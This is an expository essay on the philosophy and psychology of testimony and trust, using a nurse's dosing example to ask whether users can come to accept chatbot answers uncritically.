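# Belief produced by a speaker's influence: can AI systems induce uncritical trust?

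## What it means to believe something because of who says it

In philosophy, testimony is one person telling another something. It includes a witness's evidence in court, a friend's report of last night's score, a page of a textbook and a stranger's directions to the station. The epistemology of testimony is the study of when a hearer has good reason to believe what she is told. Psychologists study what actually makes hearers believe it. People may accept a claim because the speaker is senior, fluent or kind to them, and would have accepted the opposite claim from the same person just as readily. Both questions now arise for AI systems too, since many people ask chatbots for information and act on the answers.

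### One dose and four ways of believing it

A nurse needs to know how much of a painkiller to give a patient. A colleague tells her the right dose is ten milligrams, and she believes it. This description could fit four quite different situations.

She might check the colleague's answer by looking up the drug in a dosing table, allowing for the patient's weight and age, and arriving at ten milligrams herself. Or she might skip the check because they have worked together for six years and his answers were right whenever she looked them up. If he is new to her, she might ask whether he is sure and take his word when he replies that he will answer for it. Or he might be new and promise nothing, and she might have no idea what his job is, but believe him because she is impressed by his calm, deep voice and the way he carries himself like the most important person on the ward.

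A *ground* is a consideration that bears on whether a claim is true and that the believer relies on in accepting it. The patient's weight is a ground for the nurse who checks, and the six years of good answers are a ground for the nurse who knows the record. *Influence* is the power of a speaker's standing, manner or relationship to the hearer to make the hearer accept a claim, with or without grounds. The impressive stranger has influence but supplies no ground. It is disputed whether the nurse who takes the colleague's word has a ground. He has taken responsibility for the dose being right, but people sometimes vouch for false claims, and she does not know how often he does.

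The line between ground and influence is less clear than the example suggests, because a speaker's manner can carry information. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, points out that hearers can often tell from tone of voice and bearing whether a speaker is sincere. A nurse who takes a steady voice as a sign of sincerity has a ground for believing the speaker, though a modest one. The voice is a pure influence only if it makes her believe him without her taking it as a sign of anything, so that she would go on believing him even after learning that he talks that way about everything.

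*Deference* is accepting a speaker's verdict because the speaker gave it, instead of assessing the question oneself. Every nurse in the example defers except the one who checks, so deference does not distinguish good ways of believing from bad ones. Some philosophers defend a strong form of deference called pre-emption, in which an authority's verdict replaces the hearer's own reasons instead of being weighed with them.

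The colleague's record is also a different kind of evidence from the patient's weight. The weight is evidence about the dose, while the record is evidence about the colleague's reliability and bears on the dose only indirectly. Evidence about the reliability of a source or a piece of reasoning is called *higher-order evidence*, and evidence about the question itself is called first-order evidence. The philosophers Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, illustrate the difference with another drug dose. Anton, an anaesthetist, studies a patient's data and correctly concludes that dose B is right and dose A is not. The chef from the hospital cafeteria then confesses to having put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors in that state pick the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef is mistaken, since the mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but Anton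 has no reason to suspect this. The patient's weight and age are first-order evidence about the dose, and the chef's confession is misleading higher-order evidence.

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* ties it to the believer's own capacities, performance and evidence, but cautions that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find. Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, separates evidence that a belief is irrational from evidence that the believer is unreliable. The broader sense also covers the reliability of someone else, such as the colleague. Philosophers also disagree about what higher-order evidence should do to a belief. In the encyclopedia's example, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying at an altitude where pilots get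 such calculations right only half the time. Some hold that she must now doubt that she has enough fuel, since flying on would be reckless. Others reply that the altitude's effect on her reasoning has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

A speaker's track record is only one sort of higher-order evidence about him. Fricker thinks that understanding why he said what he said is better evidence, and should take precedence when the two conflict. For example, a nurse who knows that her reliable colleague has been awake for thirty hours has reason to give his track record less weight that night.

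### Reliance and trust

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on or adopting a source's output, with or without an attitude of trust. If the ward's rules require the nurse to follow her colleague's instructions, she may draw up ten milligrams while privately distrusting his judgement.

Trust is an attitude that, for most philosophers, includes reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's that is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Philosophers disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier thought it had to do with the other person's goodwill, which is why people feel betrayed by a faithless friend but only disappointed by a broken alarm clock. Hawley thought it had to do with commitment. In her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague always brings too much lunch and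 someone else gets used to eating the leftovers. That person relies on the leftovers but has no reason to feel betrayed on a day without any, because the colleague never committed to providing them.

On either account, one can reasonably ask whether anyone can trust a machine. Karen Jones held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed that an agent might be artificial. Paul Faulkner's distinction is more useful here. *Predictive* trust is relying on another party and believing that they will come through. *Affective* trust adds the expectation that they ought to come through and will do so for that reason. A person can have predictive trust in a colleague, a dosing table or a chatbot without deciding whether any of them has a will. In the plain sense, then, trusting a speaker means expecting what they say to be right, whether or not the hearer also thinks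 the speaker owes them that.

### What causes a belief and what justifies it

Where a belief came from, whether it is justified and whether it is true are separate matters. The nurse who was swayed by a deep voice may well be right about the dose, since most people who volunteer a dose on a hospital ward have some idea what they are talking about. The nurse who relied on her colleague's six years of good answers may be wrong if the colleague misread the chart this time.

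Trust can be rational, because it rests on good evidence, even when the trusted person turns out not to deserve it. Someone may also trust a notoriously unreliable friend who for once proves reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia's entry describes an account on which such trust is successful without being competent. So whether a belief is true or false does not show whether the believer was gullible.

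A harder case is the nurse who knows her colleague's record well but, on this occasion, is moved by his voice. The record is a good reason to believe him, but she does not use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* summarises Robert Audi's view that beliefs from testimony form directly and can still be justified by other beliefs that played no part in producing them. If Audi is right, her belief may be justified even though influence produced it. The record is still not a ground in the sense defined above, because her acceptance does not rest on it. To find out what it does rest on, one would have to know whether she would have believed him without the record, and whether she would have believed him without the voice.

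### Why accepting something unchecked is not yet a fault

Even the nurse who checked relied on other people's word. She read a table, but people she has never met ran the trials, did the sums and printed the results. Almost everyone learned how blood circulates and where the continents lie by taking other people's word for it. David Hume wrote in 1748 that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what other people report. Thomas Reid, his contemporary, observed that trust in others' word is strongest in childhood, before experience could have supported it, and weakens as people gain experience.

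Hearers cannot check everything they are told, because they can seldom test a speaker's honesty or competence during a conversation, and a test often requires more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of asking Bill to confirm that Alice is reliable, then asking Carly to confirm that Bill is, in a chain that either circles back to Alice or never ends. Social norms have adapted to this difficulty by discouraging open checks. The entry's 2006 version describes someone who asks a stranger for directions and then asks a second passer-by in full view of the first. The stranger would be offended, and the asker would be embarrassed if their eyes met.

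Philosophers disagree about what makes all this acceptance reasonable. Reductionists require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists grant her a presumptive right to believe what people tell her, which lapses when she has reason to doubt it. Fricker is a reductionist and thinks a blanket presumptive right would license gullibility. Even so, she accepts that children could not acquire a language or a picture of the world without simply trusting people. She also lets adults assume by default that a stranger who seems sincere is right about his own name, what he had for breakfast or the objects in front of him. This default applies only while the hearer stays alert, and only to topics on which people are nearly always right. On other topics, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's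 competence. A drug dose presumably falls outside the default, so even if the nurse is entitled to believe the impressive stranger about where he works, she may not be entitled to believe him about the painkiller.

Relying on testimony in general leaves hearers open to being misled. Faulkner argues that hearers want the truth, whereas speakers want hearers to believe them, because that is how speakers get others to think and act as they wish. Mona Simion replies that a speaker who wants to be believed may also want to tell the truth, which seems right for most ordinary talk. The difference between what speakers and hearers want is a reason for hearers to be somewhat alert, but not to be suspicious of speakers in general.

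### Uncritical trust

Fricker says that someone who believes a speaker without assessing him at all believes "blindly, uncritically". Assessment in her sense doesn't require vetting the speaker, only that the hearer would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. Much of this is unconscious, and may surface only in a remark such as "I didn't like the look of him". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some non-reductionists require a similar sensitivity to such signs.

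*Uncritical trust* is acceptance that does not vary with the signs of reliability or error available to the hearer. Suppose a colleague correctly told two nurses that a dose was ten milligrams, and both believed him and drew it up. The first nurse would have stopped if he had said a hundred, because a full vial holds twenty, and she would have asked him to look again if she had seen him reading the wrong chart. The second, whose trust is uncritical, would have drawn up whatever he said. Both nurses believed and did the same thing, so a single act of acceptance cannot reveal the difference between them. A measure of uncritical trust therefore has to compare acceptance across cases in which the signs differ.

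Asking the two nurses would not settle the question either, because the alert one may be unable to name the cues she responded to, and one or both of them may express agreement while privately having doubts.

The word "available" matters in the definition. If the colleague makes an honest mistake that nothing in his manner, the chart or the vial reveals, a nurse who believes him is unlucky, but her trust may still be fully critical. Fricker thinks that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner and that sincere error is much harder to spot. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose in the same even prose as a right one, its manner doesn't help the user detect the error. She can judge the answer only by its content and what she knows of the chatbot's record.

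The signs a listener responds to must also be real signs of error. Suppose a nurse becomes less confident in what a colleague tells her when he avoids her eye, but not when he names ten times the usual dose. She is responding to his manner, which may be unrelated to whether he is wrong. Critics of reductionism cite findings in social psychology that people are poor at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false, though other researchers dispute this conclusion. If the critics are right, watching the speaker may help less than Fricker hoped, and knowing the subject may help more.

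Slight monitoring does not destroy trust. The alert nurse trusts her colleague, on conditions that he happens to meet, while staying ready to notice a dose of a hundred milligrams. One might object that all trust is uncritical, since to trust somebody is to stop watching them. Baier compared trust to a plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and a person who secretly tails a friend's car to make sure he drives straight home has plainly stopped trusting him. But the nurse monitors her colleague far less closely than that.

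### Three views of where the fault lies

There are three competing views of how a hearer can go wrong in believing a speaker. According to the influence view, a speaker's standing, manner or relationship to the hearer can produce belief without grounds. The hearer goes wrong whenever she accepts something in this way, even if it is true. According to the deference view, it is rational to replace one's own judgment with a reliable speaker's. The hearer goes wrong if she defers without good reason to think the speaker reliable, or despite evidence that he is not. According to the assurance view, a speaker who tells somebody something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it that is not evidence. The hearer would go wrong if she believed as though someone had given that assurance when nobody had. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* develops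 the assurance view from the difference between believing a speaker and believing a statement.

The views differ on ordinary mistakes. Suppose the colleague with the six-year record vouches for a dose that is wrong, nothing signals the error, and the nurse gives it. On the deference view, she has done nothing unreasonable. On the assurance view, he has let her down, and she is entitled to hold him to account. On the influence view, no one can judge the case until they know whether she believed him because of his record or his manner.

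## The view that a speaker's influence can produce belief without grounds

The influence view depends on the causal claim that a speaker's influence alone can make a hearer believe something. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several mechanisms that might support this claim, but for most of them it is hard to show that the hearer was not simply treating the speaker's standing as evidence.

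### Suggestion and prestige

The word "suggestion" was once a medical term for what a hypnotist does to a patient. Social scientists borrowed it to explain crowds and ordinary agreement, and many of them thought these differed from hypnosis only in degree. In the 1900s the psychologist William McDougall defined suggestion as communication that leads a person to accept a proposition with conviction "in the absence of logically adequate grounds for its acceptance", and later writers often repeated his definition. He thought people were especially open to suggestion when they knew little about the subject or found the source impressive.

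Whether a belief counts as suggestion depends on what makes grounds "adequate". Someone who takes a doctor's word about her kidneys hasn't studied kidneys, but she has a reason to believe him, since doctors are usually right about them. If that reason is adequate, her belief is not a case of suggestion. Otherwise, most of what anyone learned at school counts as suggestion, and the term no longer identifies a fault. The influence view therefore requires cases in which the speaker's standing leads the hearer to believe something even though she does not take that standing as a sign of competence or honesty.

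In the 1930s psychologists looked for such cases by attributing the same sentence to different people. In the best-known experiment, from 1936, Irving Lorge showed people each of a series of quotations twice, once under its real author's name and once under somebody else's. He asked how far they agreed with each quotation and how much they respected the people named. They tended to agree more with a quotation when it was attributed to someone they respected. Since the words were the same, it was natural to conclude that the named author's prestige had produced the extra agreement.

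Solomon Asch rejected this conclusion in an article on suggestion, prestige and imitation in the Psychological Review (1948). One of Lorge's quotations was Thomas Jefferson's statement that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing, as necessary in politics as storms are in nature. Some readers saw it under Lenin's name. Asch asked students to explain what the sentence meant. Those who thought it was Jefferson's wrote about peaceful political agitation, while those who thought it was Lenin's wrote about revolution. Asch argued that the two groups were judging different claims. A reader who favours agitation but opposes revolution will agree with the first claim and not the second, without any special deference to Jefferson.

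The two readings predict different results. If prestige acts directly on belief, a respected name should raise agreement even with a sentence that has only one possible meaning. If Asch is right, the effect should be smaller for less ambiguous sentences, and people should paraphrase a sentence differently depending on who is named as its author. His students did give different paraphrases, which is good evidence about the sentence they read but much weaker evidence about one like "the dose is ten milligrams", which means the same thing whoever says it.

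A third explanation, besides Lorge's and Asch's, is that readers might reasonably give Jefferson's opinion of rebellion some extra weight because he helped to found a republic. Changing the name under a quotation changes both the author's prestige and the reader's evidence about the author's competence. To separate the two, an experimenter would need readers who knew that the prestige was no guide to competence.

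### Adopting the beliefs of a superior

An experiment by Brand and colleagues comes close to this. The philosopher Tooming (2021) describes it in *Politics of Folk Psychology* while arguing that social rank affects what people believe. Participants answered quiz questions in two rounds and could copy other players' answers. In one condition, they saw the players' scores in the first round. In the second round, they could look at either the players' ID numbers, which were useless, or how often other people had copied each player. Most used the copying counts, which were a fair guide because people had been copying players with high scores. In the control condition, people had seen only ID numbers in the first round, so a much-copied player was no more likely to be right than anyone else, and participants did not favour the most-copied player. When participants could see the scores directly,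 they preferred the scores.

These participants used prestige as a ground for belief. They relied on it when it was associated with past success, and stopped when it wasn't or when they had a better ground. This counts against a version of the influence view in which prestige compels belief regardless of what the hearer knows. But it doesn't rule out influence in other settings. The quiz players were anonymous, so nobody heard a commanding voice or stood to gain by pleasing a superior.

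Tooming's own proposal, the Adoption-by-Attribution model, is that when a person attributes a belief to someone of higher standing, she is disposed to adopt it herself. He observes that working out what somebody believes means considering a claim about the world, which one can then agree or disagree with. Disagreement is uncomfortable because it raises the question of which person is mistaken. Whether a person agrees depends partly on evidence, but Tooming argues that it also depends on rank. He cites a study in which children aged three to five preferred the word of a dominant individual to that of a subordinate one, with dominance measured by physical strength or the ability to impose goals on the other. He also relies on Daniel Williams's argument that human belief is sensitive to social rewards. If agreeing with superiors is rewarded, people may come to share their beliefs.

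On this model, the superior doesn't have to say anything. A junior nurse might guess from a consultant's expression that he thinks a patient is exaggerating her pain, and begin to think so too, even if the guess is wrong.

Tooming presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing, and he places considerable limits on it. People seldom adopt a belief that seems completely unreasonable to them or that contradicts what they can plainly see. Evidence that the superior is unreliable on the topic can remove the disposition. The disposition may not extend to superiors outside one's own group, or to beliefs one could never express, since others can't reward a belief they never hear about.

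Cases in which the evidence of unreliability never reaches the hearer are more troubling. Prestige usually begins in real competence but can outlast it, and Tooming points out that people of high standing can draw attention to the occasions when they were right and away from those when they were wrong. In such a case, the superior's competence at first gave the hearer a ground for believing him, but she may go on believing him in just the same way after he has lost that competence.

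### Whether understanding begins with acceptance

In Tooming's model, the hearer adopts a belief only if the person who holds it outranks her. In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the more radical proposal that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it, and can reject it only afterwards, with further effort. The idea goes back to Spinoza, whereas Descartes held the more familiar view that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it.

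Gilbert and two colleagues tested the idea in 1990 by interrupting people while they learned. Volunteers read statements about the vocabulary of a language they didn't know, such as "a monishna is a star", and a moment later the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone then sounded, and they had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they tried to remember which statements had been true. If Descartes was right, an interruption should cause mistakes in both directions, because it disturbs the step at which people mark a statement as true or false. If Spinoza was right, it should disturb only rejection, so people would remember false statements as true but not true ones as false. The volunteers made the mistakes Spinoza's view predicts.

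In a 1993 follow-up, people read crime reports that contained some false statements, printed in red so that readers would know to disregard them. Some readers saw false statements that made the crime look worse, and others saw ones that made it look milder. Readers who had to watch for a particular digit at the same time recommended about eleven years in prison after the damning statements and about six after the milder ones. Readers who could give the report their full attention did not show this pattern.

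If Gilbert was right, a speaker who wants to be believed doesn't need to give grounds or even have an impressive manner. He only has to keep the hearer from making the effort to reject what he says, and a hearer who is tired, busy or at ease may not make that effort anyway. Belief without grounds would then be very common. However, the hypothesis isn't about influence as such. Gilbert's volunteers read text on a screen with no one of any standing behind it. A speaker's standing would matter only if it made the hearer less inclined to check.

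Later experiments narrowed the hypothesis. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov observed that the false statements in Gilbert's study gave people little to remember, because learning that a monishna is not a star does not tell anyone what it is. When they used statements that are informative if false, such as that a certain person owns a television, interruptions no longer led people to misremember the false ones as true. In 2009 Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people with relevant background knowledge could reject false statements even while distracted by a second task. Chris Street and Daniel Richardson reported in 2015 that the early lean towards "true" disappeared when people could answer that they were unsure, so it may have been partly a guess made because they had to choose between true and false.

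Gilbert's hypothesis still has defenders, including the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Some of them distinguish beliefs that people form automatically from beliefs they endorse on reflection, and Tooming uses this distinction to separate his model from Gilbert's. But if automatic belief is only a brief first stage, the hypothesis is less useful for predicting what a hearer would later say she believes. People often ask for help with subjects they know nothing about, and the hypothesis looks most plausible there because they have no knowledge with which to reject a claim.

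### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

A hearer might also fail to check what a speaker says because she decided long ago that the speaker is reliable. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher Nguyen describes a kind of trust that consists in no longer asking whether something will do its job. His examples are mostly objects. When he crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, he has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it, so he examines it before each step. On a pavement, he trusts the ground and walks along thinking about other things. Similarly, a novice climber halfway up a wall depends on the rope for her life but keeps worrying about it, while an experienced climber gives it no thought.

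This kind of trust involves two dispositions. A person who trusts a source on some topic is disposed to accept its claims immediately and to turn aside questions about whether she should. Nguyen compares the second disposition to a resolution, which is an intention combined with a further intention not to reconsider it. Both dispositions can be overridden. She might trust a friend about films in general and still doubt him about the cast of one film, if she had good reason to. But it takes more to reopen the question than it would have taken to sway her while she was still making up her mind.

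Nguyen's account of a car accident shows that this attitude can change while a person's opinion of others stays the same. A driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and would have given the same estimate of how considerate the average driver is, but he could no longer stop thinking about his reliance on them. People can also gain the attitude without changing their opinion. Beginning climbers who have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use often can't stop worrying about the rope, and one training method has them jump off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them.

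Nguyen does not regard the unquestioning attitude as irrational in itself. People have limited attention, and someone who questioned everything she relied on would get very little done. Even a person reasoning by herself needs this attitude. In a long argument, she has to accept her earlier conclusions from memory, without the evidence for them, because she can't hold all of it in mind at once. Nguyen thinks that trusting another person's word is similar, because the hearer receives a conclusion without its support and relies on someone else's deliberation.

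Nguyen's account therefore supports the influence view less than it may seem to. The experienced climber has caught herself on that rope hundreds of times. Her confidence rests on this even though she never thinks about it, so she has a ground, in the terms used for the nurse and her colleague. Nguyen explicitly separates how someone came to trust from what trusting consists in. He also allows for trust that never had reasons behind it, as when his toddler eats whatever Nguyen hands him. An observer who sees only that a person has stopped asking questions can't tell whether the trust has a ground.

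Nguyen's account is more useful to the influence view when the trusted thing changes. A rope wears out, and a climber who doesn't think about her rope may not notice. Complex technology changes more often and less visibly. Nguyen notes that Google Search could change how it works without its users knowing, and that those who trust it let it direct their attention almost as if it were part of their own minds. He calls people "technologically gullible" if they build new technology into their thinking too quickly, without considering what they are letting in. He therefore finds fault with how readily a person adopts the trusting attitude.

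Unquestioning trust also overlaps with uncritical trust, but the two differ. Unquestioning trust survives small signs of error but not large ones, whereas fully uncritical acceptance would be unaffected by either. Only an experiment could show how large a sign has to be before a particular user of a particular system notices it.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapt the idea of ungrounded acceptance to AI. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI system that a person draws on. They call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts the AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation.

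They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, which is handing a particular task to a tool while continuing to think about the problem. Someone who adds up a bill with a calculator is offloading, because she decides what to add and would notice if a meal for two came to nine thousand dollars. In their scheme, a person who offloads thinks about the question, consults the machine, and then thinks about the result, fitting it into what she already knows. A person who surrenders has at most a brief intuitive reaction to the question before she turns to the machine. She takes its answer as her own without checking it, and may come to believe that the reasoning was hers.

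It isn't always clear whether a person is offloading or surrendering. Shaw and Nave give navigating by GPS as an example of offloading, but they also list following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets as an example of surrender. Both descriptions could be right, since one driver might check the directions against the road signs while another follows them without checking. The distinction depends on what the user is thinking, so of two users who enter the same answer, one may be offloading and the other surrendering. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a chatbot often adopted its wrong answers, but some of them may have thought about the answer and found it convincing.

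Shaw and Nave use theories of the two human systems to explain why fluent and confident answers would lower scrutiny. On those theories, people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel uncertain. A person working alone on a hard problem usually gets stuck somewhere, which makes her slow down. If she gets a complete, smoothly written answer within seconds, she may never get stuck. She has no answer of her own for it to conflict with, the prose doesn't feel difficult, and further thought may seem unnecessary. Shaw and Nave also expect that an awkwardly written answer, or one that contradicts what the user expected, could prompt her to think harder. They expect surrender to be more likely when people are short of time, know little about the subject, face a complex task or already trust AI.

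This account is plausible, and it fits with research Tooming cites in which children more readily accepted what confident speakers told them. But Shaw and Nave's own experiments did not compare a confident chatbot with a hesitant one, so the results can't show how much of the acceptance was due to confidence. The experiments instead varied whether the chatbot was right, how much time people had, and whether correct answers earned money and feedback. A user might also have good reason to take confidence as a sign of accuracy, if the system tended to hedge when it was likely to be wrong.

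Shaw and Nave describe surrender as "not inherently irrational", because a system that handles large amounts of data or estimates risks better than its user can be worth deferring to. On the influence view, the user's reason for deferring also matters. Suppose a user adopts an answer from a very accurate chatbot, but would have adopted the same smooth paragraph from one she knew to be unreliable. Her belief then does not rest on the chatbot's accuracy, and on this view she has gone wrong even though her answer is correct.

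## The view that deferring to a reliable speaker is rational

If a speaker is usually right about a subject, his claim about it is evidence that the claim is true. On the deference view, this explains much of what looks like influence. A nurse may believe a consultant more readily than a porter about a dose simply because consultants are more often right about doses. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much more readily she should believe the consultant.

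### How far a speaker's word should move a hearer

Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the right dose is ten milligrams, and a colleague then tells her that it is. How far this should raise her confidence depends on how likely he would be to say "ten" if ten were right, and how likely he would be to say it if ten were wrong. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

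posterior odds = prior odds × P(speaker says p if p) / P(speaker says p if not-p)

The nurse's prior odds that ten milligrams is right are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If her colleague would say "ten" with probability 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 9. Her posterior odds are 2.25, a probability of about 0.69. She ends up less than 90% sure because she began by thinking ten milligrams unlikely.

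If the colleague recommends ten milligrams for every patient on the ward, he would say "ten" whether or not it was right. The ratio is then 1, and her confidence should stay at 0.2.

The ratio also depends on how a speaker's mistakes are spread. Suppose there are ten possible doses, and the colleague is right 90% of the time but otherwise picks one of the nine wrong doses at random. When ten is the wrong dose, he will say "ten" only about 1% of the time. The ratio rises to 81, and the nurse's confidence should rise to about 0.95. A specific answer from a fairly reliable speaker can therefore be much stronger evidence than a yes or no from the same speaker.

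The same calculation applies to a speaker's manner. If he sounds certain in 80% of his right answers and 40% of his wrong ones, the ratio is 2, so his certainty is modest evidence that he is right. If he always sounds certain, his certainty is not evidence that he is right.

On this approach, a belief is produced by influence when the listener's confidence changes by more than the likelihood ratio warrants. If the nurse's confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.95 when her evidence supports only 0.69, something else, such as her colleague's voice, may have caused the rest of the increase. The relevant ratio is the one supported by her own evidence about him. Otherwise, a nurse deceived by expertly forged credentials would count as influenced, even though she had good reason for her belief.

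This makes the test hard to apply. A hearer who changes her belief too much may have honestly overestimated the speaker's reliability. Another may reach the right level of confidence for a bad reason, like the nurse who knows her colleague's excellent record but is persuaded by his voice. Too large a change is therefore a sign of influence, but its absence doesn't rule influence out.

### Judging the source and the claim together

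Hearers seldom know how reliable a speaker is, but what he says can help them to estimate it. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, compared two mathematical models of how this works. In the first, by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either reliable, and reports the truth, or unreliable, and in effect flips a coin. Suppose a hearer gives a claim a probability of 0.2, and gives a stranger a probability of 0.5 of being reliable. If the stranger asserts the claim, she should raise its probability to about 0.43 and lower the probability that he is reliable to about 0.29. If she had started by giving the claim a probability of 0.8, she should raise its probability to about 0.92 and the probability that he is reliable to about 0.62. In the second model, by Olsson and Angere, a source can also be "anti-reliable",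 meaning that it tends to assert falsehoods. A hearer should become less confident of a claim when such a source asserts it.

In the first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing they found various claims on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. When 79 online workers did the same task, the changes were larger, with a rise of 2.2 points and a fall of 1.7.

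Collins and colleagues take the drops as support for the second model. But people who read a claim with no name attached may assume it comes from an ordinary source, then lower their rating when they learn the source is unreliable. They would then be withdrawing trust based on that assumption, without treating the speaker's word as evidence against the claim.

Other participants rated the speakers' reliability before and after reading their claims. Expected claims raised a speaker's perceived reliability by about half a point in both samples. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the first sample, but the result in the second was inconclusive. In a final experiment, which did not mention reliability, 416 people rated how convincing they found a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. They found it 0.64 points more convincing if the same speaker had earlier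 said something expected rather than unexpected.

These results show that people's judgments of a source and its claim influence each other, even when people have only a job title and a sentence to go on. They don't show that people adjust by the right amount, because nobody can say how much a nurse's word should add to a claim's convincingness rating. The speakers were also only described in writing, so the results don't cover the effect of a commanding voice.

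Judging sources by their claims is reasonable, but a hearer who does this and starts with a false belief will tend to lose confidence in people who try to correct her. Collins and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to political polarisation. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that tells a user what she already thinks should gain credibility with her, whether or not she is right.

### Whether hearers may presume that speakers are trustworthy

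The non-reductionists described earlier think hearers may presume that a speaker is trustworthy until they have reason to doubt it. One argument for this starts from the fact that people gain knowledge from what others tell them. If hearers could not independently confirm that a speaker was trustworthy, they could gain this knowledge only if they had a right to presume it.

Fricker accepts that people gain knowledge in this way but thinks hearers can confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. She thinks the argument against this confuses two tasks: showing that testimony in general is reliable without relying on any testimony, which she agrees is hopeless, and showing that a particular speaker is sincere and competent on a particular occasion. A hearer needs to do only the second, and often can. For example, a hearer may know that a man is usually wrong about history and still have good reason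 to believe him when he says he has a headache.

Fricker also argues directly against the presumptive right. Everyone who speaks a language knows that people sometimes lie and often make mistakes, especially about certain subjects. If a significant proportion of statements are false, a hearer should not infer that a statement is true merely because somebody made it. In terms of the formula, the presumptive right would let a hearer give every speaker a high likelihood ratio without evidence that the speaker deserves it.

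On everyday subjects, Fricker asks only that hearers stay alert to signs of untrustworthiness, and on subjects where people are often wrong, she asks that they also know something specific about the speaker's competence. The usual reply is that nobody could check every speaker, but she doesn't demand that. Defenders of the presumptive right could also require alertness, but Fricker argues that the right would then lose its point, which was to excuse hearers from paying attention. The remaining disagreement is about whether hearers have to be alert and, on subjects where people are often wrong, whether they also need to know anything about the speaker before they believe him.

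Hearers may also have more evidence about strangers than the reply assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people act on what others tell them and would notice if it were usually wrong. Lying is generally more trouble than honesty, and liars risk their reputations. Speakers also have little reason to make wildly implausible claims, such as that it snowed in Miami Beach in July, because they know hearers will dismiss them. This evidence lets a hearer reasonably estimate how reliable a stranger is about the time or the way to the station. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot, because it comes from experience of people, who mostly stay quiet about subjects they know nothing about.

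How much confidence a hearer needs also depends on the stakes. Fricker notes that people are less ready to accept a claim unchecked when an error would have serious consequences. A 0.69 probability that a forecast of rain is right might be enough for deciding to take an umbrella, but a nurse should look up a drug dose that has the same probability of being right.

### Epistemic vigilance

Fricker thinks ordinary hearers do monitor speakers, at least to some extent. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and colleagues (2010) developed this into a psychological theory. They proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Their argument is partly evolutionary. Speakers often stand to gain by misleading people, so if hearers believed everything, they would stop benefiting from communication. Since people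 still listen to one another, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, but not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also track where others are going, usually without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody walks erratically.

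The theory conflicts with Gilbert's proposal that people first accept what they understand and examine it only when circumstances require. Sperber and colleagues ask how people would recognise those circumstances if they were not already vigilant. They suggest that hearers work out what a claim means and assess its trustworthiness at the same time. To understand a speaker, hearers must consider what would follow if he were right, but they can do this without believing him.

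Much of the evidence comes from children. By age two, they often try to correct statements they believe to be false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are well-meaning and who have been accurate before. Four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false, even when he presents himself as honest. So children learn to distinguish between speakers early, though this doesn't show how reliably adults do it.

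However, the same article also reviews evidence that people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they have had training and the liars are three years old. This is a problem for Fricker's reliance on a speaker's manner. The article also reviews evidence that people form general impressions of trustworthiness very quickly. In one study, participants' trustworthiness ratings of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. A mechanism for detecting trustworthiness may therefore respond to unreliable signs of it.

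The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has challenged the theory's account of why communication is reliable. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies that hearers' vigilance is a large part of why speakers are honest. If so, vigilance might work even though hearers seldom catch a liar in the act, because speakers who lie often enough will eventually be found out. But this protects hearers only from speakers who would mind being found out, and it does little about honest mistakes. A chatbot doesn't worry about its reputation, although the company that sells it might. The evolutionary argument supports at most the conclusion that vigilance has worked well enough among humans, and leaves open how well vigilance works with a new kind of speaker.

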